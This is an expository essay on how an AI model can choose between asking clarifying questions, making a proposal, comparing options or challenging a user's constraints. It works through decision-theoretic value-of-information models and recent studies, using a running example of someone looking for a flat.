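# When an AI assistant should ask, propose, compare or challenge in helping someone decide

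## The choices an assistant faces when it helps with a decision

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy, whether to see a doctor, or how to divide shifts among staff. The assistant, a chat program that runs on a large language model, has to decide both what to recommend and how to reply. It can ask for more information, recommend something at once, lay out several options, or question what the person has said. This choice affects how good the final decision is, how long it takes, and how carefully the person considers it before agreeing.

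Suppose Maya, who is about to start work at a hospital in a city she barely knows, writes to an assistant that can search rental listings. She needs a flat by September, can pay at most £1,100 a month, and wants somewhere nice and quiet. The assistant could send back any of these:

- A clarifying question: "Will you mostly be working days or nights?"
- A proposal: "I'd take the one-bedroom on Mill Lane. It's £1,050, on a quiet street, 35 minutes from the hospital by bus."
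- A comparison: "Two flats fit. Mill Lane is quiet but 35 minutes away. Station Road is £1,090 and a ten-minute walk, but it's above a bar."
- A stated trade-off: "At your price you can have quiet or close. Everything within a fifteen-minute walk is on a main road."
- A challenge: "Is £1,100 in rent the right limit? From Mill Lane you'd pay about £80 a month in bus fares, so a dearer flat near work could cost you less overall."

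Replies often combine these. A proposal can end with a question, and the challenge above is phrased as one. That is a reflective question, meant to make Maya think again, rather than a clarifying question, which the assistant asks to get information.

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, similarly describe the designer's problem as deciding when to ask, propose or challenge, how to present trade-offs, and whether to show one solution at a time or several. They think this style of interaction can matter as much as the underlying mathematics. Their experiment on school start times in San Francisco compared assistants with different tools and background instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of interaction style.

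Maya's search for a flat illustrates the terms that recur in this research. She is the decision-maker, the person who makes the choice and lives with the result. Her £1,100 limit is a hard constraint, which rules out any flat that costs more. When the assistant challenges her in the list, it is suggesting that this limit is more flexible than she thinks. Quiet is a preference, and she might give up some of it for a shorter trip to work. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for her, say 0.8 for Mill Lane and 0.6 for Station Road. People don't think in such numbers, but researchers use them to measure how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Preference elicitation means finding out what Maya values, by asking her, offering her choices or watching how she reacts to proposals. A simulated decision-maker is a language model that researchers instruct to play someone like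 Maya, with fixed preferences that the assistant under test cannot see. Overreliance means accepting the assistant's advice when it is wrong. Maya would be overrelying on the assistant if she signed for Mill Lane on its recommendation when a compulsory £90 service charge took the flat over her limit.

### Why the choice is hard

Maya's request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out things the best answer depends on. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a set of everyday scenarios around such gaps. In one, a shopper must have a smart lock installed within a week but hasn't said whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. Both are possible within the week, so the assistant can't infer from the deadline which to arrange.

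People vary a great deal in how much they leave out when they ask for help with a decision. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) contrast two users, one who wants a quiet laptop under $1,500 with a 14-inch screen and at least 16GB of memory, and another who asks for any laptop and isn't sure what they need. They searched 1.77 million opening messages in public chat logs and found 16,447 that asked for help deciding something about the user's own situation. In the largest collection of logs, about one in six of these requests was long but poor in information, with plenty of background around a vague question. Assistants tended to answer these briefly and vaguely, without asking for clarification.

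Asking people what they want is less helpful than one might hope, because they often can't say. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked MBA students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made, and then to tick what mattered on a prepared list of 28 items. The 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 items on average, but only 6.0 of those matched anything they had written themselves. 71% of the students had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the top one. The ticks probably overstate how much the students had forgotten, because a printed list can suggest new ideas as well as remind people of old ones. But this is less likely to explain why they left out objectives they ranked so highly. If people miss this much about a decision they have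 already made, an assistant that asks Maya what matters to her should expect to hear only about half of it.

Seeing a concrete option can help people discover some of the preferences they couldn't state beforehand. Drawing on earlier fieldwork, Drossman and colleagues describe parents and school officials who learn which trade-offs they can accept only when they see an actual schedule. In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) assume that travellers, too, may know how they feel about an itinerary without being able to name their preferences in advance. This seems true of most people looking for a flat. But both teams built this assumption into their simulations, so the simulations aren't evidence for it.

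Then there is the split in what each side knows. The assistant can search every listing in the city; Maya knows that she sleeps badly and that her sister will visit on weekends. Neither can simply tell the other everything. Lin and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem in which assistant and user look for the decision *W* and the messages *m* that maximise

R(W) − Σ C(m)

where R(W) is the value of the decision to the user and C(m) is the cost of a message in time or effort. A message is worth sending only if it improves the decision by more than it costs.

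The effort a message requires of the user is harder to measure than the formula suggests. Drossman and colleagues counted turns and ignored the length of each reply, on the grounds that the main burden on people is understanding and evaluating each solution. That reasoning seems sound, but it also implies that some turns take more effort than others. Maya can answer "days or nights?" in a word, while a comparison of six flats might take her the evening, yet each counts as one turn. When the user can easily correct a result, it may also be better to act and wait for the correction than to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this possibility in its estimate of the value of information, which is how much better the decision is likely to be with an answer than without one.

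### From the reference desk to the chatbot

Librarians worked on this problem long before computers existed. Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, traces what became known as the reference interview to Samuel Swett Green, a librarian in Worcester, Massachusetts, who argued in 1876 that catalogues weren't enough and that librarians should talk to readers about what they needed.

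The best-known analysis of how librarians clarify questions is Taylor's 1968 paper, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*. It distinguished four stages of a question: a need the person can't yet put into words, a rambling description in their head, a clear statement, and the version they present at the desk, which they have trimmed to fit what they expect the library to hold. The librarian's job is to work backwards from the trimmed version. In one case, a request to confirm that a certain place existed turned into a search on rat repellents. The librarians told Taylor that people often can't define what they want but can explain why they need it, which suggests that a clarifying question could ask about the reason. His evidence came from long interviews with specialist librarians, whose clients tended to be motivated and critical, and he had no figures on how often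 a first question is misleading.

Operations researchers, who build mathematical models to find good schedules, routes or budgets, met the same difficulty. They had powerful methods for solving a problem once someone had stated it. *Problem and Opportunity Identification in Management Science* asks how the analyst knows that this problem is the one the client wants solved. *What's the Problem?*, an introduction to methods for structuring problems, complains that the field's traditional techniques give remarkably little help in deciding what the problem is. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Facilitated modelling in operational research*, contrast two ways of working. In the traditional "expert mode", the consultant builds a model, solves it and recommends the result. In the alternative, the consultant and client do the whole job together, starting with deciding what the problem is. An assistant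 that recommends a single flat to Maya and gives a reason is working in expert mode.

Software designers took up the question once programs began to act on guesses about what users wanted. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for sharing the initiative between user and machine. Several apply directly to Maya's assistant. A program should take account of its uncertainty about the user's goals, use dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties while weighing the risk of bothering the user needlessly, and make its results easy to refine. When uncertain, it should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly.

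His test case was LookOut, a program that read email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It then waited, asked, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. To compare acting with waiting, Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants help or doesn't:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

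expected utility of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Acting and not acting have equal expected value when the probability that the user wants help is p\* = L / (L + G), where *L* is what the user loses if the program acts and the help is unwanted, and *G* is what the user gains if the help is welcome. Above that threshold, the program should act. With invented figures of 0.8 for *L* and 0.6 for *G*, it should be 57% sure before it acts. If the user can dismiss a wrong guess with one click, *L* might fall to 0.3, and 33% is enough. LookOut asked the user when its estimate was too low to act on but too high to ignore. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it did less, opening the calendar at the relevant week and leaving the rest to the user.

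This is still a good way to think about asking and acting, but LookOut dealt with an easy case. It offered one service to someone who presumably knew whether they wanted it. Maya has dozens of flats to choose from and only a partial idea of what she wants, and the scheme doesn't include comparing or challenging.

Language models widened the range of replies an assistant can give. Earlier tools mostly let people adjust settings or fill in forms, which works for those who already think in terms of constraints and weights. A language model can turn a remark like "mornings are hard for our families" into a change to a mathematical model, run the solver and explain the result in ordinary words. One program can now interview people as a librarian does and calculate as an analyst does, so someone has to decide how it should divide its turns between the two.

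### What counts as a good outcome

The most direct measure is the quality of the decision. Drossman and colleagues score a conversation by dividing the utility of the solution it reached by the utility of the best possible solution. If Mill Lane (0.8) is the best flat on the market and Maya takes Station Road (0.6), the conversation scores 0.75. Researchers usually measure effort in turns or minutes, and they measure satisfaction by asking people afterwards. They also look at whether the person can still spot errors, such as missing the service charge that takes the cost over Maya's limit.

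Ownership, meaning whether people regard the choice as theirs and will stand by it, is the hardest of these to measure and the easiest to leave out. When a choice affects many people, ownership can determine whether it is adopted, and an option that nobody adopts has no value however well it scores. Drossman and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to change Boston's school start times with optimisation software failed because the people affected felt excluded from the process.

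These outcomes can move in opposite directions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with 180 participants, those who first answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the answer and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it broke a requirement in their instructions. Measuring only satisfaction would have made the questions look like a clear improvement. Effort is also hard to interpret, since a short conversation may mean that the assistant was efficient or that the person settled early for a mediocre option.

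### What each kind of evidence can show

Decision theory can be used to work out exactly when a question is worth asking, but only after someone supplies the probabilities and utilities, which the assistant lacks. Simulated decision-makers let researchers run thousands of conversations and score each against preferences they wrote themselves, but real people may behave differently. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one assistant on customer-service tasks and found that its success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were politer than real ones and asked more questions. On the hardest tasks, which the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with real Americans. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, found that simulators given a profile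 of the user rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7, although the tasks were maths tutoring and document writing, which are quite different from choosing a flat. Tests on fixed prompts can measure how often a model asks questions, but not whether the questions help anyone. Experiments with people measure checking and overreliance directly, but usually on decisions without consequences. Zheng and colleagues, for example, paid participants about £3 to choose flats and cars they would never rent or drive. Chat logs contain many real decisions, but as Baek and colleagues point out, they never reveal the user's actual preference. A log might show Maya thanking the assistant without showing whether Mill Lane suited her. Developers' published rules record how a company wants its assistant to behave, but tests or logs are needed to find out whether it does.

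## Decision theory: when a question is worth its cost

A question can be worth Maya's time only if at least one of her possible answers would change the recommendation. If the assistant would suggest Mill Lane whether she works days or nights, it has no reason to ask which.

Decision theorists quantified this idea in the 1960s. The usual starting points are Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). In these works, a decision-maker can pay for a sample or an experiment before committing. An assistant that can ask a question before it recommends is in the same position, except that the user spends the time and effort to answer.

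### The value of an answer

Write θ for what Maya wants, b(θ) for the probability that the assistant assigns to each possibility, and U(θ, a) for the utility to her of option *a*. If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If it asks question *q* and hears answer *y*, it revises its probabilities to b_y and chooses again, this time expecting V(b_y). Before asking, it doesn't know which answer will come, so it averages over them:

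V_after(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference, and the assistant should ask only if that exceeds the cost *c* of asking:

VoI(q) = V_after(q) − V(b) > c

Suppose Maya has narrowed her choice to two flats. Flat A is next to the hospital, and flat B is cheaper but far out. From what she has written, the assistant estimates a 0.6 probability that she mostly wants a short commute and a 0.4 probability that she mostly wants low rent. The utilities are invented.

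| | Wants short commute (0.6) | Wants low rent (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Flat B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

Without asking, the assistant should recommend A, which has an expected value of 6.8. If it first asks whether the commute or the rent matters more and Maya answers truthfully, it can recommend A if she says the commute and B if she says the rent. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so the question is worth 2.8. If the effort of reading and answering it takes away 1, asking is still better, at 8.6. If the effort takes away 3, asking yields only 6.6, and the assistant should recommend A without asking.

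This is Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure, the expected increase in utility. Howard used the buying price, the most the decision-maker should pay for the answer. The two are equal in this example because cost is simply subtracted from utility.

An answer that takes no time or effort to get can't lower the expected value of the decision, since the assistant can always ignore it and recommend what it would have recommended anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves this for any fixed set of options. The proof requires that the assistant revise its probabilities correctly and that the question change only what the assistant knows, and both conditions are hard to meet.

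### Proposing and waiting for a correction

The assistant could also learn what Maya wants by recommending flat A and seeing whether she objects. Suppose that objecting costs her 1, after which the assistant switches to B. The expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (9 − 1) = 9.2

This beats the 8.6 from asking, because Maya has to answer a question every time but has to make a correction only in the 40% of cases where A is wrong. Asking would not do as well unless a correction cost at least 2.5.

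But the calculation relies on Maya noticing when A is wrong for her. If she misses half of the mismatches, in those cases she ends up with a flat worth 2 to her instead of a net value of 8 after correcting the proposal. The expected value of proposing falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) = 8.0, which is worse than asking. In general, it is 9.2 − 2.4*m*, where *m* is the share of mismatches she misses, so the two strategies are equal when she misses a quarter. Proposing is therefore a better way to learn about things users can check at a glance, such as the rent, but a poor way to learn about things they will discover only later. Zheng and colleagues' participants sometimes accepted answers that broke their own instructions, so a miss rate of a quarter seems plausible.

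### Why confidence is the wrong thing to measure

Many systems use a simpler rule and keep asking until the model is, say, 90% confident. In the two-flat example, a wrong choice leaves Maya 7 worse off in either case (3 instead of 10, or 2 instead of 9). The question is therefore worth 7 times the probability that the assistant's first choice is wrong. If the question's cost is 1, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 86% sure. If a wrong choice lost her 70, it should ask unless it is almost 99% sure. If a wrong choice lost her only 1.5, it should never ask, because even at fifty-fifty the answer is worth only 0.75. There is therefore a correct confidence threshold for each decision, as there was in Horvitz's LookOut, but it differs between decisions.

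*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) compares two rules for when to stop asking, using two guessing games with the same cost per question. A correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. In the diagnosis game, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence wrongly settled on irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. The value-of-information rule kept going because another question was still worth 0.70 and cost 0.05, and it reached the right answer, constipation, after thirteen. In the animal game, this rule stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the confidence rule went on to seventeen. The team picked this one pair of games to illustrate the mechanism.

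Information gain is a more sophisticated measure with a similar weakness. It counts how many bits of uncertainty an answer is expected to remove. Asking Maya "commute or rent?" removes 0.97 bits. Asking whether she prefers gas or electric cooking removes a full bit if the assistant has no idea which she prefers, so it looks like the better question. But if both flats have electric hobs, her answer can't help her choose between them. *CLAIM* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty about how to answer the request rather than about the user. It has several language models answer the request, groups their answers by meaning, repeats this with a simulated reply to each candidate question, and picks the question that most reduces the variation in meaning. The hob question would score zero. But the measure still doesn't account for how much it matters to the user which of the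 remaining answers is right.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

The formula needs probabilities, likely answers and utilities, and nobody hands these to an assistant. Dong and colleagues get most of them by prompting the model itself:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, or each illness they might have.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, restricted to yes-or-no or multiple choice so that the possible answers can be listed.
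3. For each possibility, it predicts how the user would reply. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities gives the chance of hearing each answer.
4. The program adds each imagined question and answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program works out the best action after each answer, averages the results, and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. It asks the question with the largest surplus, or acts if none has one.

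The utilities come from the task. The team tested the rule on the guessing games, which had 100 possible animals and 15 possible illnesses, and on flight recommendation and online shopping. In the flight task, the model received a user's choices from five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the shopping task, the team deleted details from the request, so that a red medium Adidas T-shirt became "a t-shirt". The team compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to decide when to ask, and stopping at a set level of confidence.

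With GPT-4.1, the rule identified 76% of the animals after about 12 questions and 78% of the illnesses after about 8, compared with 59% and 65% for the best confidence threshold. On flights, the rule reached the same reward with 1.5 questions as the fixed policy did with four. On shopping, it matched a 90% confidence threshold in both score and number of questions. When the penalty in the guessing games was only 0.01 per question, asking a fixed number up to the limit did slightly better than the rule, with a combined score of 14.40 against 14.14. This is roughly what one would expect, because working out which questions to skip gains little when the penalty for asking is so small.

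The team also varied the cost in the guessing games, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and tuning the alternatives separately at each cost.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (ask nothing) | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. I think the last row is more informative than that count. With correct inputs, a rule that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost can't do worse on average than never asking. In that row it did do worse, so the model must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. The team also found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals, which would produce this kind of error. The lead of 1.36 at a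 cost of 0.05 is also less certain than it looks, because the appendix gives 4.05 against 3.79 for the same model, games and cost.

### REVOIR and assistance games

Dong and colleagues' conversations end as soon as the assistant acts. *Rational Clarification*, from September 2026, drops that restriction. Its method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), treats the conversation as an assistance game, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. User and assistant are two players with a single shared reward, but only the user knows what the reward depends on. The assistant therefore does well only by finding out what the user wants and acting on it. In REVOIR's version, the reward is

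R = G(s, θ) − C

where G is how well the final state *s* serves the user's intention θ, and C is the cost to the user of reading, writing and receiving wrong answers. Solving such a game exactly is out of reach when the moves are sentences, so REVOIR looks one exchange ahead.

In the question-answering version of REVOIR, the language model proposes five readings of the request and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR scales these scores to add up to one and uses them as probabilities. The model then drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user who meant each reading. The probability-weighted average of these ratings, minus any cost, is the immediate value of acting. Next, the model drafts five questions. For each question and each reading, it simulates the user's reply, revises the probabilities, writes a new answer and rates that answer. REVOIR asks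 the best question only if its value after costs is higher than the value of acting.

When the user can correct the assistant, the value of acting includes a second attempt:

value of acting ≈ immediate value + P(correction) × (value after correction − cost of correction)

REVOIR sets P(correction) to one minus the probability of the most likely reading. In the two-flat example, that would be 0.4, the probability that flat A is wrong. This assumes that users catch every mismatch.

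The main test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. A model judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answering immediately scored 0.49, while a version that could see the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.62, so there wasn't much room for questions to help. The comparison of interest is between REVOIR and a copy of it that maximises information gain instead, given the same limits on free words per message:

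| | Questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, no corrections allowed | 5.2 | – | 0.55 |
| REVOIR, corrections allowed | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Information gain, no corrections allowed | 8.2 | – | 0.53 |
| Information gain, corrections allowed | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked less than half as many questions and scored slightly higher. The information-gain version hardly changed, because its objective doesn't account for wrong answers becoming easier to fix. At the tightest word limit, though, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections rose slightly when corrections became available, from 1.9 to 2.2.

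REVOIR's advantage here is mostly that it saves the user effort rather than giving better answers. ReAct, a standard prompting scheme in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting and decides when to ask, also scored 0.57 with corrections, but needed 5.1 questions and corrections to do so.

The gains were larger on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B, an assistant that never asked questions satisfied 28% of the preferences, and one that asked constantly satisfied 52% after 22 questions. A model that earlier researchers had trained for the task satisfied 44% after about 10 questions. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% after 2 questions, or 56% for users unlike any it had seen. Without those examples, it satisfied 50 to 52%, about the same as constant asking.

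In the cooking results without examples, REVOIR did well only when it tracked the probability of each preference separately. When it guessed at complete sets of preferences, it satisfied 33 to 36%, no better than ReAct. Both versions used the same decision rule, which suggests to me that the hard part is estimating what the user might want, and that the rule is of little help to an assistant that does this badly.

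More reasoning didn't make models ask more sensibly. The team ran GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its score didn't rise steadily with effort. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer and rarely consider whether the user should clarify the request first. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

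When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned and then answered without asking anything, it outscored every method that asked questions, because its long answers covered several readings of the question. For the Santa question, it listed actors from four productions. The judge didn't penalise length, so the score probably overstates the benefit of this approach, but giving several answers can partly substitute for asking a question.

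### Do people ask this way?

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, February 2026) reports two experiments testing whether people weigh uncertainty against cost when they help each other. If they do, an assistant that did the same would at least behave in a familiar way. The paper measures expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For a question that resolves all the uncertainty, expected regret equals the value of information, so it is 2.8 in the two-flat example.

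In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either four drinks or eight, and the customer was either equally likely to want each type or almost certain to want one type. With eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they listed everything instead.

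The team's fitted model explains this. If the right short answer is worth 1, reading out the long list costs about 0.32 and the short list about 0.11. People start to favour asking when their expected regret passes roughly 0.18, and only the uncertain bartender with eight drinks has an expected regret above that level. Versions of the model that ignored either cost or uncertainty fitted worse.

The second experiment gives the theory less support. Another 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways to an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" There were one, two or three cabinets, and in other scenarios a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Having some uncertainty rather than none raised the rating for asking by 20 points. Adding a third possibility, which raises the chance of a wrong pick from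 a half to two thirds, did not raise it further. More serious mistakes raised it by only 4 or 5 points. Uncertainty had nearly the same effect whether mistakes were serious (21 points) or minor (19), although the theory predicts a much larger effect when they are serious.

Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret the results as a rational trade-off with a soft threshold. A more cautious reading is that people respond only coarsely to both factors and often ask if they have any doubt at all. Neither experiment varied the cost of asking, the part of the rule that matters most to someone whose assistant keeps interrupting them.

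### Several tasks and one person

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the user could be attending to. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model one person overseeing several AI agents, each missing a piece of information. In each period, an agent can either search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't need it, and it can also queue a question for the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to delay, searching, interrupting the person and taking up their time to answer.

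Take an agent that has already asked and has nothing else to do. It should keep searching while the person is away as long as

q × (η + w/a) > c

Here *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, η the person's cost of answering, *w* the cost of each period of delay, *a* the chance that the person is available in a given period, and *c* the cost of a search. A successful search saves the person from having to answer and avoids the expected wait of 1/*a* periods. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the information, so at some point the agent should stop looking.

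An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than an idle one. It can keep working while it waits for an answer, whereas searching the records would interrupt that work. An idle agent has no work to interrupt, so it may as well search first. In one of Wang and colleagues' numerical examples, adding one unit of work raised the probability that the person answered from 0.5 to 0.75. So an assistant that asks few questions isn't necessarily well designed.

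Agents' questions also can't be given fixed priorities, because the order in which to answer two of them can depend on a third. Maya, for example, might have one agent booking a removal van, which is urgent, and another choosing her broadband. The van agent needs a date that is probably in her email, and the broadband agent needs something that probably isn't. With only these two agents, and the numbers that Wang and colleagues chose, she should answer the van question first. If a third agent is ordering curtains, which isn't urgent but needs an answer only she can give, she should start with broadband instead, even though nothing about the van or the broadband has changed. The van agent will probably find the date in the meantime, leaving her free to answer the curtain question.

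Wang and colleagues' solution estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another by competing for the person's attention. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking. In a test where language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks, the method reduced cost by 11% compared with a policy that ignored this competition, when the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost. The 11% is an average over ten sets of tasks, and the reductions varied widely among them, though the average is close to the 9% that their model predicted.

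Comparing questions from unrelated decisions also requires a common scale. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure and Howard's buying price can rank such questions differently unless the decision-maker is indifferent to risk (has linear utility). So if Maya is risk-averse, there may be two defensible answers about which question is worth more.

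The model leaves out the option that did best in the two-flat example, which was to act on a guess and wait for a correction. It also assumes that every answer its agents receive is right.

### Testing the assumptions

Every version of the rule treats the cost of asking as known. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to the tenth question as to the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification. REVOIR assigns no cost to messages below a word limit, so a short but difficult question could have no cost. I don't think this makes the rule unusable, because a rough estimate will often do. In the two-flat example, the right choice between asking and acting is the same for any cost below 2.8. Precision matters more in close cases, and in choosing between a question and a proposal, where the difference was only 0.6.

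The probabilities are less reliable, since they are a language model's guesses about a stranger. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that when probabilities are ambiguous, the value of information can be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. The guarantee that a free answer never hurts therefore holds only if the probabilities are well defined and the updating is correct.

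A question is also worth less if the answer may be wrong. Suppose Maya gives the wrong answer one time in five, perhaps because wanting low rent sounds more sensible than wanting a lie-in. Each wrong answer leads to a flat worth 7 less, so the expected value after asking drops from 9.6 to 8.2, and the question is worth 1.4 instead of 2.8. If she is wrong more than about a quarter of the time, the question is not worth a cost of 1. She could answer wrongly without lying. In a study by Bond and colleagues, students failed to list half of what mattered to them in a decision they had already made.

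The theory works less well for preferences that don't exist until someone asks. In the formula, θ is fixed and the answer reveals it. But if Maya has never thought about whether she prefers a short commute or low rent, the question may lead her to form a preference, or to focus on commute and rent and forget about noise. The question has then changed her thinking as well as informed the assistant, so the proof that an answer can't hurt when getting it takes no effort no longer applies. The formula can also undervalue a proposal for the same reason, because Maya might learn something about herself from seeing flat A that she couldn't have told the assistant beforehand. One could add a term for this, but I don't know how anyone would estimate it.

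Looking only one question ahead causes a problem that is easier to solve. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be worth asking because it makes later questions useful. Suppose the default flat is worth 6, and another with a parking space is worth 8 if Maya both owns a car and works nights, when no buses run, and 3 otherwise. Each condition has an independent probability of one half. Learning only that she owns a car raises the second flat's expected value to 5.5, which is still below 6, so the question looks worthless. The same is true of asking whether she works nights. But knowing both answers would raise the expected value of the decision from 6 to 6.5. If each question costs 0.1, the assistant should ask about the car and, if she has one, about her shifts. A one-step method would ask neither question. Calculating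 several steps ahead solves this, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly. On a related issue, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) argues that existing frameworks predict that the timing of questions has an effect in long tasks but don't measure it.

Finally, the users in most of these tests were language models that knew what they wanted and answered precisely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instructs its simulated user to answer only the one thing asked, in under 20 words, and to push back if a question is vague. REVOIR gives its simulated user a statement of what it meant and tells it that it knows exactly what that was. The team also tried an inattentive version that replied to a fifth of clarifications with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still performed well. However, such noncommittal replies are much less damaging than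 confident wrong answers.

They also asked nine people to read finished conversations, take the role of the user and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. According to the researchers, six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The sample is small and the readers were playing a part, but REVOIR assumes that users will always correct such mismatches. If real users leave many of them uncorrected, REVOIR will overestimate the value of answering first and lead to too few questions.

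## Decision theory: what several options can reveal

An assistant can also learn what Maya wants while advising her, by showing her two flats and seeing which one she picks. If she picks the one next to the hospital over a cheaper one far out, she probably cares more about the commute than the rent, even if she has never put it to herself that way.

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, under broad assumptions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about. The assistant therefore doesn't have to show Maya flats she would never live in to learn the most about her. It can show her flats she will probably like. The longer journal version, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), works out how far this holds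 when people choose unreliably.

### Adding a third flat

Suppose Maya's shortlist also includes flat C, a mid-priced place halfway out, which is worth 7 to her whichever she cares about more. The other numbers stay the same.

| | Wants short commute (0.6) | Wants low rent (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Flat B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Flat C | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

C is the best single proposal because Maya would find it acceptable in either case. For the same reason, the assistant learns very little about what she wants if she says yes, and she may sign for C without hearing about a flat worth 9 or 10 to her.

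When the assistant shows several flats, what matters is how good the one she picks will be. Viappiani and Boutilier call the expected value of that pick the expected utility of selection (EUS). For a set of options *S*,

EUS(S) = Σ b(θ) Σ P(x | S, θ) U(θ, x)

The first sum runs over the things Maya might want and the second over the options in the set. P(x | S, θ) is the probability that she picks option *x* if θ is what she wants. If she always picks the option that suits her best, the second sum is the utility of that option, so A and B together are worth 9.6. Leaving effort aside, asking her directly which she cares about more and then recommending a flat is worth the same.

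A set's value as a question can be higher than its EUS, because the assistant can respond to Maya's pick by recommending a flat outside the set. If she picks C over A, for instance, she must want low rent, and the assistant can suggest B.

| Pair shown | Maya takes the flat she picks (EUS) | The assistant recommends again after her pick |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| A and C | 8.8 | 9.6 |
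| B and C | 7.8 | 9.6 |

Maya's choice from any of the three pairs would reveal the same amount about what she wants, but only the pair A and B includes the right flat in both cases. C is the best flat to propose alone, but it isn't in that pair. A single proposal should be a compromise between the things Maya might want, whereas the flats in a pair should each suit her in a different case.

Viappiani and Boutilier give a starker example, taken from Price and Messinger. A customer is equally likely to be a video editor who cares only about a laptop's speed or a traveller who cares only about its battery. Of four laptops, the two middling ones have the highest expected utility, at 0.55 each, but showing both yields only 0.60. The fastest laptop and the longest-lasting one have an expected utility of 0.525 each, but showing both yields 1.0. A list of the top-scoring options can therefore be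 poor, because they may all be versions of the same compromise.

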